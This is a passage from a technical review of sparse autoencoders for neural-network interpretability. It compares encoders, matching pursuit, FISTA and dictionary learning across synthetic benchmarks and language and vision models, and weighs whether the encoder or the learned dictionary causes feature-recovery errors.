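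Overfitting is a weaker reason to restrict the encoder in an SAE than in a VAE. The Gemma Scope SAEs that Vafaii and colleagues used for comparison were trained on 4 to 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while the VAE experiments used tens of thousands of images at most. A restricted encoder could still influence which dictionary an SAE learns, by favouring features that a single linear map can read. That would help if the language model also reads its features with a single linear map. If the model extracts some features over several layers, the restriction would bias the SAE away from their true directions.

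## How much does a stronger encoder gain?

In small synthetic tests, replacing the single-layer encoder with a deeper network or with per-input inference raises the correlation with the true codes by about 0.1. On language models, stronger encoders usually reconstruct activations better. Better reconstruction is weak evidence of better codes, because on synthetic data the encoder with the best reconstruction recovered the true features poorly.

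### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues generated codes with 16 features, exactly three of them active, and multiplied them by a dictionary with eight dimensions. They compared four methods:

- a standard SAE
- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a hidden layer of up to 1,024 units between the activation and the code
- sparse coding, which solves the lasso by gradient descent for each input and learns its own dictionary
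- a hybrid, which takes a dictionary from a trained SAE and solves the lasso with it for each input.

The MCC score for the codes measures the correlation between recovered and true strengths here, rather than the match between directions. This version requires the true codes and ignores errors in scale.

| Setting | Methods compared | MCC of the codes |
|---|---|---|
| True codes available for training | SAE, MLP | Widest MLP about 0.1 above the SAE |
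| True dictionary given, codes unknown | SAE, MLP, lasso for each input | MLP nearly 10% above the SAE, lasso highest |
| Neither known | All four | Sparse coding over 10% above the others, MLP slightly above the SAE |

The setting with the true dictionary comes closest to isolating the amortization gap. When neither the dictionary nor the codes are known, sparse coding also learns a dictionary about 10% better than the SAE's, which partly explains its more accurate codes. The hybrid did no better than the SAE in that setting, which suggests that the learned dictionary is a second source of error.

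Even the best scores were far from 1, peaking at about 0.75 with the true dictionary. One reason is the sign problem described earlier, since about half of the strengths are negative. An encoder that returned every positive strength exactly and zero otherwise would have an MCC of only about 0.73. The MLP ends in the same nonlinearity as the SAE, so signs do not explain its lead over the SAE. They may explain part of the lasso's lead, since the lasso objective allows negative strengths.

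The MLP's extra accuracy requires more computation: by the paper's operation counts, an MLP with 256 hidden units needs about 24 times as many operations per input as the SAE at this size. During training, MLPs of every width passed the SAE's final score after about the same total computation.

The sparse coding runs probably understate how well per-input inference can work. Their gradient descent left many tiny non-zero strengths, so technically every feature was active. When O'Neill and colleagues solved the lasso with least angle regression, a standard algorithm from statistics, both the codes and the dictionary improved.

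### Larger problems and unequal frequencies

O'Neill and colleagues repeated the test with known codes at N = 1,000, M = 200 and K = 20, using 500,000 samples. The MLP's lead over the SAE grew slightly.

The formulas for typical codes suggest why the larger problem suits a stronger encoder. At that size, basis pursuit should need roughly 100 dimensions, while thresholding needs about 760 to find every active feature, even when all have equal strength. The 200 available dimensions are therefore enough for basis pursuit but far too few for thresholding. The small problem is harder for per-input inference. Candes and Tao found that, with M equal to half of N, basis pursuit worked up to about 0.17N active features. For N = 16 that is 2.7 features, and the test has three.

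In a sweep over N and M, with three or nine active features, sparse coding had a higher MCC than the SAE almost everywhere, and its lead was larger where compressed sensing predicts that the code is recoverable. An amortization gap should produce this pattern, because a better search can gain little where the activation does not determine the code. The MLP and the SAE scored about the same across the sweep, with the MLP slightly ahead at larger M. Each method learned its own dictionary, so the sweep does not separate the effects of inference from those of dictionary learning.

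Real features differ in how often they occur. In another version of the data, a few features were both more frequent and stronger than the rest, following a Zipf distribution, in which frequency is inversely proportional to rank. With known codes, the MLPs' MCC rose from about 0.6 to 0.8, and with a known dictionary the best score rose from about 0.75 to 0.85. With neither known, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, and sparse coding still led, but by less. A likely explanation is that inference gets easier when the same few features account for most activations, while learning the direction of a rare, weak feature gets harder.

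### Features from GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three encoders on 406 million tokens of activations from GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Another language model, GPT-4o, explained 500 features from each method, then used each explanation to predict where the feature would be active. The median prediction score was 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding.

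O'Neill and colleagues attribute the sparse coding result to poor tuning, so it is not evidence against per-input inference. They have no explanation for the MLP's advantage. The result answers the worry that stronger encoders' features would be too unnatural for people to interpret, but a feature can be easy to describe even if GPT-2 doesn't use it.

### Hard thresholding and matching pursuit

Vompa tested two encoders that compute a residual. The first, IHT-SAE, starts from an ordinary TopK code and refines it by iterative hard thresholding. Each step measures the residual along every learned direction, adds a fraction of those measurements to the current strengths, and again keeps only the K largest.

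The second uses matching pursuit, which Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) turned into an SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. It starts from an empty code. At each step it picks the feature whose direction best matches the residual, then subtracts that feature's contribution. The new residual is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, which favours a different direction at the next step (*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

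Vompa's synthetic data had 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, with up to 49 active features, each with a strength of at least 0.1 before normalization. The score was F1, which combines the share of features marked as active that truly are active with the share of truly active features that the encoder marks. F1 ignores strengths and equals 1 only if the encoder marks exactly the right features. Like MCC, it can be computed only when the ground truth is known.

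A single step should do badly under these conditions. For a TopK encoder with the true dictionary and W = Dᵀ, the Gaussian estimate for typical codes gives an F1 of about 0.6 for K = 5, 0.5 for K = 10 and 0.4 for K = 20. Most of the missed features are weak. Vompa reports that learned refinement improves recovery beyond what one linear reading allows.

Matching pursuit works best when the number of steps equals K, the number of active features, which nobody knows for a real activation. It adds at most one feature per step, so with 8 steps and 32 active features its F1 cannot exceed 0.4, even if every choice is right. With more steps than active features, it may add wrong ones. Hard thresholding revises all K features at every step, so its number of steps does not depend on K, although it still needs K as a setting.

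These F1 scores also depend on the dictionary, because each SAE learned its own. The matching is lenient too, because it assigns each true feature to the most similar learned direction, even if two true features share one.

### Qwen3-4B and CLIP

Vompa then trained the same encoders on activations from Qwen3-4B and from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Every SAE could use up to 32 features per activation. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. Added loss is the increase in the model's prediction error when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

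| Encoder | CLIP, explained variance | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, explained variance | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| Hard thresholding, 4 steps | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| Hard thresholding, 8 steps | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.9989 | 0.125 |
| Hard thresholding, 16 steps | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

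On CLIP, refinement by either matching pursuit or hard thresholding helped, and most of the gain came within four steps. On Qwen3-4B, explained variance hardly changed, but matching pursuit cut the added loss by more than half. Hard thresholding did not clearly help at 4 steps and increased the loss at 8 and 16. Sixteen steps of hard thresholding take about as much computation as 32 of matching pursuit, so extra computation does not explain matching pursuit's advantage.

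Vompa attributes the difference to feature strengths, which fall steeply in Qwen3-4B and are more even in CLIP. Suppose one feature has strength 100, another has strength 1, and overlaps are around 0.05. An inactive feature that overlaps with the strong one then has a reading of 5, so a single TopK step ranks it above the weak feature. Matching pursuit picks the strong feature first. Only the weak feature disturbs that measurement, so the error is about 0.05, and subtraction leaves the weak feature almost alone in the residual. Hard thresholding adjusts all strengths together, in steps that must be small when many directions overlap. A 1% error in the strong feature leaves a residual as large as the weak feature.

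Explained variance is not very informative in such a case, because the strong feature accounts for 99.99% of the total squared strength, but the model's predictions may still depend on the weak one.

The explanation fits the data but remains untested. The strengths come from the SAEs because nobody knows the true ones, and matching pursuit tends to produce steeply falling strengths whatever the data. The explanation also doesn't make clear why added loss rose when hard thresholding went from 4 to 16 steps, a rise well outside the variation across the three training runs.

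A low added loss shows that the reconstruction preserves the information the model uses for its predictions, but the code can still be wrong. In the three-vector example, a wrong code reproduces the activation exactly, so its added loss would be zero.

### Better reconstruction with the wrong features

*SynthSAEBench* shows that this problem arises in practice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several kinds of SAE with 4,096 features on their benchmark's synthetic activations, which contain 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. The matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but had poor F1 and MCC, which here compares learned directions with true ones. Matryoshka SAEs, which train each nested subset of their features to reconstruct the activation by itself, had the best F1 and MCC despite poor reconstruction.

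Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which increases the overlaps between features. Explained variance fell for every SAE except matching pursuit, where it rose even though F1 and MCC fell. They conclude that matching pursuit exploits accidental overlaps to reconstruct activations without learning the underlying features.

A more flexible search can reconstruct well even with a dictionary unrelated to the data, which weakens the pressure on training to find the right one. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how strong this effect can be. When matching pursuit chooses 25 of 4,096 random directions to fit a vector of pure noise in 256 dimensions, it removes roughly two thirds of the vector's squared length, because some direction always happens to lie fairly close to whatever remains. In 1,536 dimensions, it removes less than a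 fifth.

The benchmark also limits how much a stronger encoder could gain in detecting features. Logistic regression probes are classifiers trained on the true labels, and each applies a threshold to a single weighted sum of the activation. They reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The best SAE reached about 0.88. On these data, one linear map with a threshold can therefore find nearly every active feature if its weights are right. The benchmark favours thresholding because the features' average strengths all lie between 4 and 5 and very weak features are uncommon. When the strengths varied more, F1 fell for every SAE.

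*Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) found the same split on Gemma-2-2B, a smaller relative of the Gemma model mentioned earlier. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better than two standard kinds at equal sparsity. But across more than 140 datasets, they did worse on sparse probing, which tests how well one or a few SAE features can classify texts. They also had more feature absorption, in which a feature for a broad concept fails to fire because a narrower feature has taken over part of its role. The slower matching pursuit SAEs took around 24 hours to train, compared with about two for a standard SAE. Chanin describes the comparison as informal.

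### How many steps to take

A small amount of refinement may avoid this overfitting. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search for better designs on *SynthSAEBench*. One of its changes was an encoder based on learned ISTA that makes a single correction from the residual, with a weight of 0.3. This encoder and four changes to training together raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, the level of the probes. Using more than three steps, or learning the weight, explained more variance but tracked the true features less well.

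A reader of the post reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different correction, which checks each active feature against the residual after the SAE has produced its code and removes the feature if it is unnecessary for the reconstruction. In both searches, the designs were tuned and scored on the same synthetic data, so some of the gain may be specific to those data. On language models, Chanin found that a weight of 0.3 seemed to break the SAE and that the effect of smaller weights could not be distinguished from noise.

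There is no agreed number of steps. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses five in all its experiments and reports that results change little between three and ten. Its encoder keeps the sign of each strength and learns a full matrix for the correction, so the two designs are not directly comparable.

The best results for per-input inference on a language model come from BeFOND. Vafaii and colleagues trained it with 524,288 features on 50 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations. It classified texts from a single feature with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE trained on the same amount of data. Its advantage was larger on RAVEL, where it scored 0.827, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK. RAVEL tests whether changing features can alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others.

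These tests measure whether features are useful, which is closer to what researchers want than reconstruction, but they do not compare codes with a known truth either. BeFOND also changes how the dictionary is learned, so its results alone cannot show how much the iterative inference contributed. Vafaii and colleagues tested a second method that infers each code iteratively but trains its dictionary with Adam, the usual optimizer for SAEs. It scored 75.1% on single-feature classification and 0.685 on RAVEL, below the single-pass SAEs on both.

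## Is the encoder or the dictionary the weaker part?

In synthetic tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs returned poor codes mainly because they had learned the wrong feature directions. Replacing their encoders with per-input inference barely helped. A TopK SAE learned nearly correct directions when there were 100 features, and its encoder was the weaker part. With thousands of features, every method that had to learn its dictionary failed, but the tests at that size used too little training data to show why.

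### Unfamiliar combinations of features

The synthetic codes have at most K active features, each with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Strengths are never negative, which avoids the sign problem in O'Neill and colleagues' tests. The number of features, N, ranges from 50 to 10,000. Most tests use K = 10 and about 2K ln(N/K) dimensions, which is 47 for 100 features and about 125 for 5,000.

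The training data leave out some combinations of features, and a separate test set concentrates on them. With three features, for example, training might include features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3 together. The task is to tell whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5.

A linear probe can be perfect on the training combinations of features and still fail on the new one. For the three unit vectors at 120 degrees, weights perpendicular to d_2 give a reading of s_1, the strength of feature 1, when features 1 and 2 are active. A threshold of 0.5 on that reading therefore always detects correctly whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. When features 1 and 3 are active, the same weights give s_1 − s_3, and the probe misses three quarters of the cases in which feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive the error for general angles and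 find that all the mistakes are misses, as they are here.

A stronger encoder can still fail on new combinations of features. In a test with three features in two dimensions, an SAE with a hidden layer of 256 units added to its encoder recovered the training combinations almost perfectly, but it assigned every activation from a new combination to a support from the training data. FISTA does not depend on which combinations were in the training data if the dictionary is right.

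### Results with true and learned dictionaries

FISTA with the true dictionary recovered the codes well at every size. The paper reports an MCC (the correlation between recovered and true strengths) of at least 0.95 for familiar combinations and at least 0.83 for held-out ones. Unfamiliarity cannot explain the difference, because this version of FISTA learns nothing from the training data. The held-out test set must be harder for some other reason, such as which features it contains. A classifier trained on the codes still had an accuracy of about 0.97 on held-out combinations.

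As the number of dimensions grew, FISTA's MCC jumped to nearly 1 at about the point compressed sensing predicts. The SAEs improved too, but levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5.

More data did not help the SAEs either. With 100 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 activations. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between running FISTA on each activation and updating the dictionary, improved from an MCC of 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 activations. ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed around 0.35 to 0.45, while JumpReLU fell from 0.45 to below 0.1.

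| Dictionary | Inference | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | At least 0.95 on familiar combinations, 0.83 on held-out ones |
| Learned with FISTA | FISTA | About 0.98 for N = 100, about 0.3 for N = 10,000 |
| Learned by the SAE | The SAE's encoder | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA | Mostly 0.15 to 0.4, but 0.87 for TopK at N = 100 |

### Freezing the SAE's dictionary

The last two rows of the table come closest to isolating the amortization gap, because both methods use the same dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze each trained SAE's decoder and ran FISTA with it, starting either from zero or from the encoder's output. After 100 iterations the starting point made no difference, as expected for a convex problem. For most SAEs, FISTA scored about the same as the encoder it replaced and far below FISTA with the true dictionary.

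The result depends somewhat on the sparsity penalty, which was 0.1 for FISTA in the main comparison. With a penalty near 0.5 and 5,000 features, FISTA reached about 0.4 on dictionaries whose encoders scored 0.25. The paper calls this gain modest, and even with the best penalty, the score was far below that of the true dictionary.

The TopK SAE is a clear exception. With 100 features, its learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and 90% of them were close to a true direction. FISTA with this dictionary reached an MCC of 0.87 on held-out combinations, about twice the MCC of TopK's own encoder in the data experiment.

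TopK's support errors also look like encoder errors. About 49% of the features it marked as active were correct. The Gaussian estimate for typical codes predicts about 56% for a TopK encoder with the true dictionary and W = Dᵀ, so most of its support errors would remain even if it had learned every direction perfectly. With 5,000 features, the same estimate is about 50%, but the paper reports 3%. At that size, the wrong dictionary accounts for most of the errors. (Two figure captions in the paper describe TopK's directions and supports as good at every size, which contradicts the main text.)

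The paper does not test a single-layer encoder with the true dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues did in 2025, but with only 16 features. For the larger tests, a rough calculation with the same Gaussian estimate gives a TopK encoder with the true dictionary an MCC of about 0.7 at both 100 and 5,000 features. FISTA scores at least 0.95 with the same dictionary. The encoder would therefore lower the MCC by about 0.25 even with the true dictionary, and swapping encoders on a wrong dictionary cannot reveal that loss.

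### Too little data for thousands of features

Classical dictionary learning also does poorly as N grows. With 5,000 features, its learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and its MCC was close to the SAEs'. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning dictionaries at scale is the main open problem.

However, the experiments that vary N use 5,000 training activations at every size. Each activation has ten active features, so with 5,000 features, each one appears only about ten times. Classical dictionary learning scored only 0.5 when features appeared about that often, with 100 features and 100 activations, and ten times as much data fixed the problem.

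A dictionary with as many columns as training activations can also memorize the data by devoting one column to each activation. Every code then has a single active feature, and the reconstruction is exact. In these data, an activation with ten active features has a length of about 1.8, while the true strengths add up to about 5. The memorizing dictionary therefore has a smaller penalty than the true one, and a perfect optimizer of the lasso loss would arrive at it rather than the true one. The paper does not discuss this possibility, which means that one would expect any method to fail at 5,000 and 10,000 features with so little data. SAEs for language models, by contrast, train on billions of activations.

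An MCC of 0.2 or 0.3 may also mean very little at this size. When a feature is active in only a few test activations, one of the thousands of learned features will often correlate with it by chance. TopK's 3% precision suggests that such scores reflect little real recovery.

Running time is another obstacle. Classical dictionary learning took about as long as SAE training at up to 1,000 features, but as much as 6,000 seconds with more features.

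### Two published conclusions

The paper's published versions differ on which part of an SAE causes its failures. In the abstract in the UAI conference proceedings (August 2026), Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failures to amortization. They write that the amortization gap "dominates all other error sources" and that per-input inference helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. In the October 2026 version and the abstract they presented at ICML 2026, they conclude instead that the dictionary is the limiting factor.

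The October version still calls the encoder the bottleneck in one passage, because SAEs score far below FISTA even when there are plenty of dimensions. But in that comparison FISTA uses either the true dictionary or one it has learned itself. Because the dictionaries differ, the difference in scores is not strictly an amortization gap, though it persists as N, M and the amount of data change. An appendix also reports that FISTA on the SAE's dictionary "consistently" improves on the SAE, most of all on held-out combinations, while the main text reports no consistent gain in accuracy.

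The frozen-dictionary test supports the October conclusion for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs and the UAI conclusion for TopK SAEs. Whether the encoder or the dictionary is weaker therefore depends on how the SAE was trained.

### Can the encoder cause the wrong dictionary?

An SAE's decoder learns from the codes that its encoder produces, so errors in the codes can lead to errors in the dictionary. If the codes f(x) are held fixed, the decoder with the lowest average squared error is

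D̂ = D · E[s f(x)ᵀ] · E[f(x) f(x)ᵀ]⁻¹,

where E is the average over the training data and the constant c is left out. If f(x) = s, this is D. If interference makes the encoder's errors depend on other features, each learned column becomes a mixture of true directions.

The three vectors at 120 degrees show how this happens. For the code (1, 0.4, 0), the ReLU encoder misses feature 2 and leaves part of its contribution in the residual. Gradient descent then moves the first column along the residual, towards d_2. If feature 1 occurs with feature 3 just as often, the opposite errors cancel. If features 1 and 3 never occur together in the training data, nothing cancels the shift, and an SAE that starts with the true dictionary moves away from it. The lasso also shifts the column, because it shrinks strengths. With a penalty of 0.1, its shift in this example is half the ReLU encoder's, and it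 disappears as the penalty goes to zero.

A restricted encoder can cause a wrong dictionary, but it may not explain the wrong dictionaries in these tests. The TopK SAE also has a single-layer encoder, yet it learned nearly all of the 100 directions. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the sparsity penalty is a more likely cause. It was 0.0001 during SAE training, a thousandth of the value used for FISTA, and these SAEs activated about 90% of their features at smaller sizes. When codes need not be sparse, many different dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well, so training does little to favor the true one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the penalty for FISTA, but only after the SAEs had finished training, when a stronger penalty could no longer improve the dictionary.

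The training loss can also favour the wrong dictionary even when inference is perfect. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that SAEs fail to recover features that form a hierarchy, even if every feature is linear and sparse. Suppose "dog" never occurs without "animal", their directions are perpendicular, and both have strength 1. The true code for a text about a dog has a total strength of 2. A single column halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with a strength of 1.41. A dictionary with this combined column and a separate column for other animals therefore has a lower lasso loss than the true dictionary, but its "animal" feature does not fire on dogs. The loss in classical sparse coding favours the same wrong dictionary.

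Restricting the encoder further can remove this error. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that using the decoder's directions as the encoder's weights prevented absorption in a small test with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, where there is no superposition. With these weights, the "animal" feature also fires on dogs, so combining the columns no longer reduces the number of active features. The fix did not fully carry over to a language model. *Broken Latents*, by the same researchers, describes problematic patterns that remained in SAEs of this kind trained on Gemma-2-2B.

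There is also some evidence that better inference during training leads to a better dictionary. In Vafaii and colleagues' experiment on explaining away, the model learned much more accurate directions when features could suppress one another. The score measures only the directions, so the better inference must have affected what the model learned.

To separate the two causes, researchers would need an experiment that varies only the encoder during training. They could train several SAEs with the same data, starting dictionary, optimizer and sparsity level, but with one, five or fifty steps of iterative thresholding in the encoder. They could then run FISTA to convergence with each learned dictionary. If the dictionaries trained with more steps gave better codes, the one-step encoder would be a cause of the dictionary errors. If all the dictionaries gave equally poor codes, the cause would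 be the loss, the data or the optimizer. Comparing each SAE's own encoder with FISTA on the same dictionary would show how much error the encoder adds at inference, after training.

In a related test, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used SAE decoders as starting points for classical dictionary learning. With 100 features and a start from TopK's decoder, the MCC rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. From a random start, it began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to catch up. For these data, nobody has reported the reverse test of starting an SAE at the true dictionary and measuring how far training moves it.

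### Refining the codes of trained SAEs

*The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* attributes several common faults in SAEs to amortization. These include absorption, dead features (which never fire), features that fire on too many inputs, and concepts split across several features. Sun, Wang and Hu tracked the faults during training and found that more sparsity usually made several of them worse. The faults became less common when they relied less on the encoder, either by refining its output separately for each input or by solving for the code from scratch.

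According to an online summary of *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, all these methods shared one decoder, and the researchers matched the number of active features. If so, the changes come from inference alone. The table shows the summary's figures for SAEs on two language models. The reconstruction error is relative, and a constant output would give a value of roughly 1.

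| SAE | Inference | Reconstruction error | Dead features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK | Encoder only | 1.499 | 30.7% | 0.225 |
| Pythia, TopK | Encoder, then ISTA | 0.087 | 2.2% | 0.134 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | Encoder only | 0.341 | 10.2% | 0.923 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | Encoder, then ISTA | 0.236 | 8.6% | 0.000 |

These results suggest that encoders cause substantial errors on real activations, but they do not show that refinement recovers the true codes. The unrefined Pythia SAE reconstructs activations worse than a constant would, so almost any correction would help it. A dead feature may also start to fire under ISTA without representing anything, because its direction received little or no training while the feature was inactive.

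According to the summary, the average amortization gap in the lasso objective fell during training while absorption and splitting got worse. If the gap directly caused these faults, they should have lessened as it fell. Another explanation, illustrated by the dog example, is that training gets better at minimizing a loss that rewards absorption.

The same paper proposes an SAE that divides its features into eight groups, each with its own encoder and limit on active features. On Pythia, this SAE had no dead features. Its absorption rate was 0.055, lower than with ISTA refinement, but its reconstruction error was higher, at 0.427. It still encodes each activation in a single pass, so its low absorption rate cannot come from per-input inference.

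### Changing the loss in vision models

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, described earlier, gives evidence that the training loss matters separately from the encoder. It combines a new encoder with extra loss terms that favour similar codes for neighbouring patches. In all 300 settings on synthetic images with known features, the new TopK SAE had a higher MCC than the standard one but reconstructed the activations less accurately. ReLU SAEs showed the same trade-off, with a higher MCC in about 86% of settings. JumpReLU SAEs improved on both measures in almost all settings.

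Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues also trained the new encoder without the spatial terms in the loss. Adding those terms raised the F1 score for finding active features by up to 6.9 percentage points. The encoder's architecture was the same in both cases, so the gain came from the change in the loss. The test does not show whether the new loss improved the dictionary, the encoder's weights or both.

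The new SAE also did better on activations from Meta's image model DINOv2. For each labelled kind of object or region, the researchers took the SAE feature that detected it best and compared its F1 with that of a linear probe. The TopK version's score rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of the probe's. True codes are unknown for DINOv2, so this measures agreement with human labels. The paper argues that, at a fixed sparsity, the dictionary with the best reconstruction may be one whose features mix several concepts. If so, a stronger encoder or a better optimizer would not be enough while the loss rewards only sparse reconstruction.

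Hindupur and colleagues doubt that any one SAE design can work for all data, because each architecture's encoder suits some arrangements of concepts and not others.

### Probing tests on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared SAEs with classical dictionary learning on two language models, by testing how well the codes could classify texts. On Pythia-70M, they trained dictionaries of 2,048 features on 50,000 tokens and used eight classification datasets, repeating each run with three random seeds. On Gemma-2-2B, they used 16,384 features. They report that the patterns from the synthetic experiments persist and that per-input inference still works at the larger size. But the margins between methods were small, and 50,000 tokens is a tiny training set for SAE research.

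Small margins are consistent with earlier work. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE features for classification with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. SAEs sometimes outperformed simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve performance.

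Probing can show that codes are useful without showing that they are correct, because a classifier needs only enough information to predict one label. If an SAE merged "Christmas" and "December" into one feature, that feature could still identify most texts about Christmas. In the synthetic tests with 10,000 features, a linear probe scored about 0.93 at ranking examples by whether feature 1 was strong, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its MCC over all features was only 0.07.

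Conversely, a method may preserve what a classifier needs without producing cleaner features. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how well linear classifiers still work after an SAE compresses the activations. Reconstruction quality did not determine which classifiers still worked. In one matched pair of SAEs on Pythia, the method designed to preserve classifiers did not help when the classifier could use only a few SAE features.
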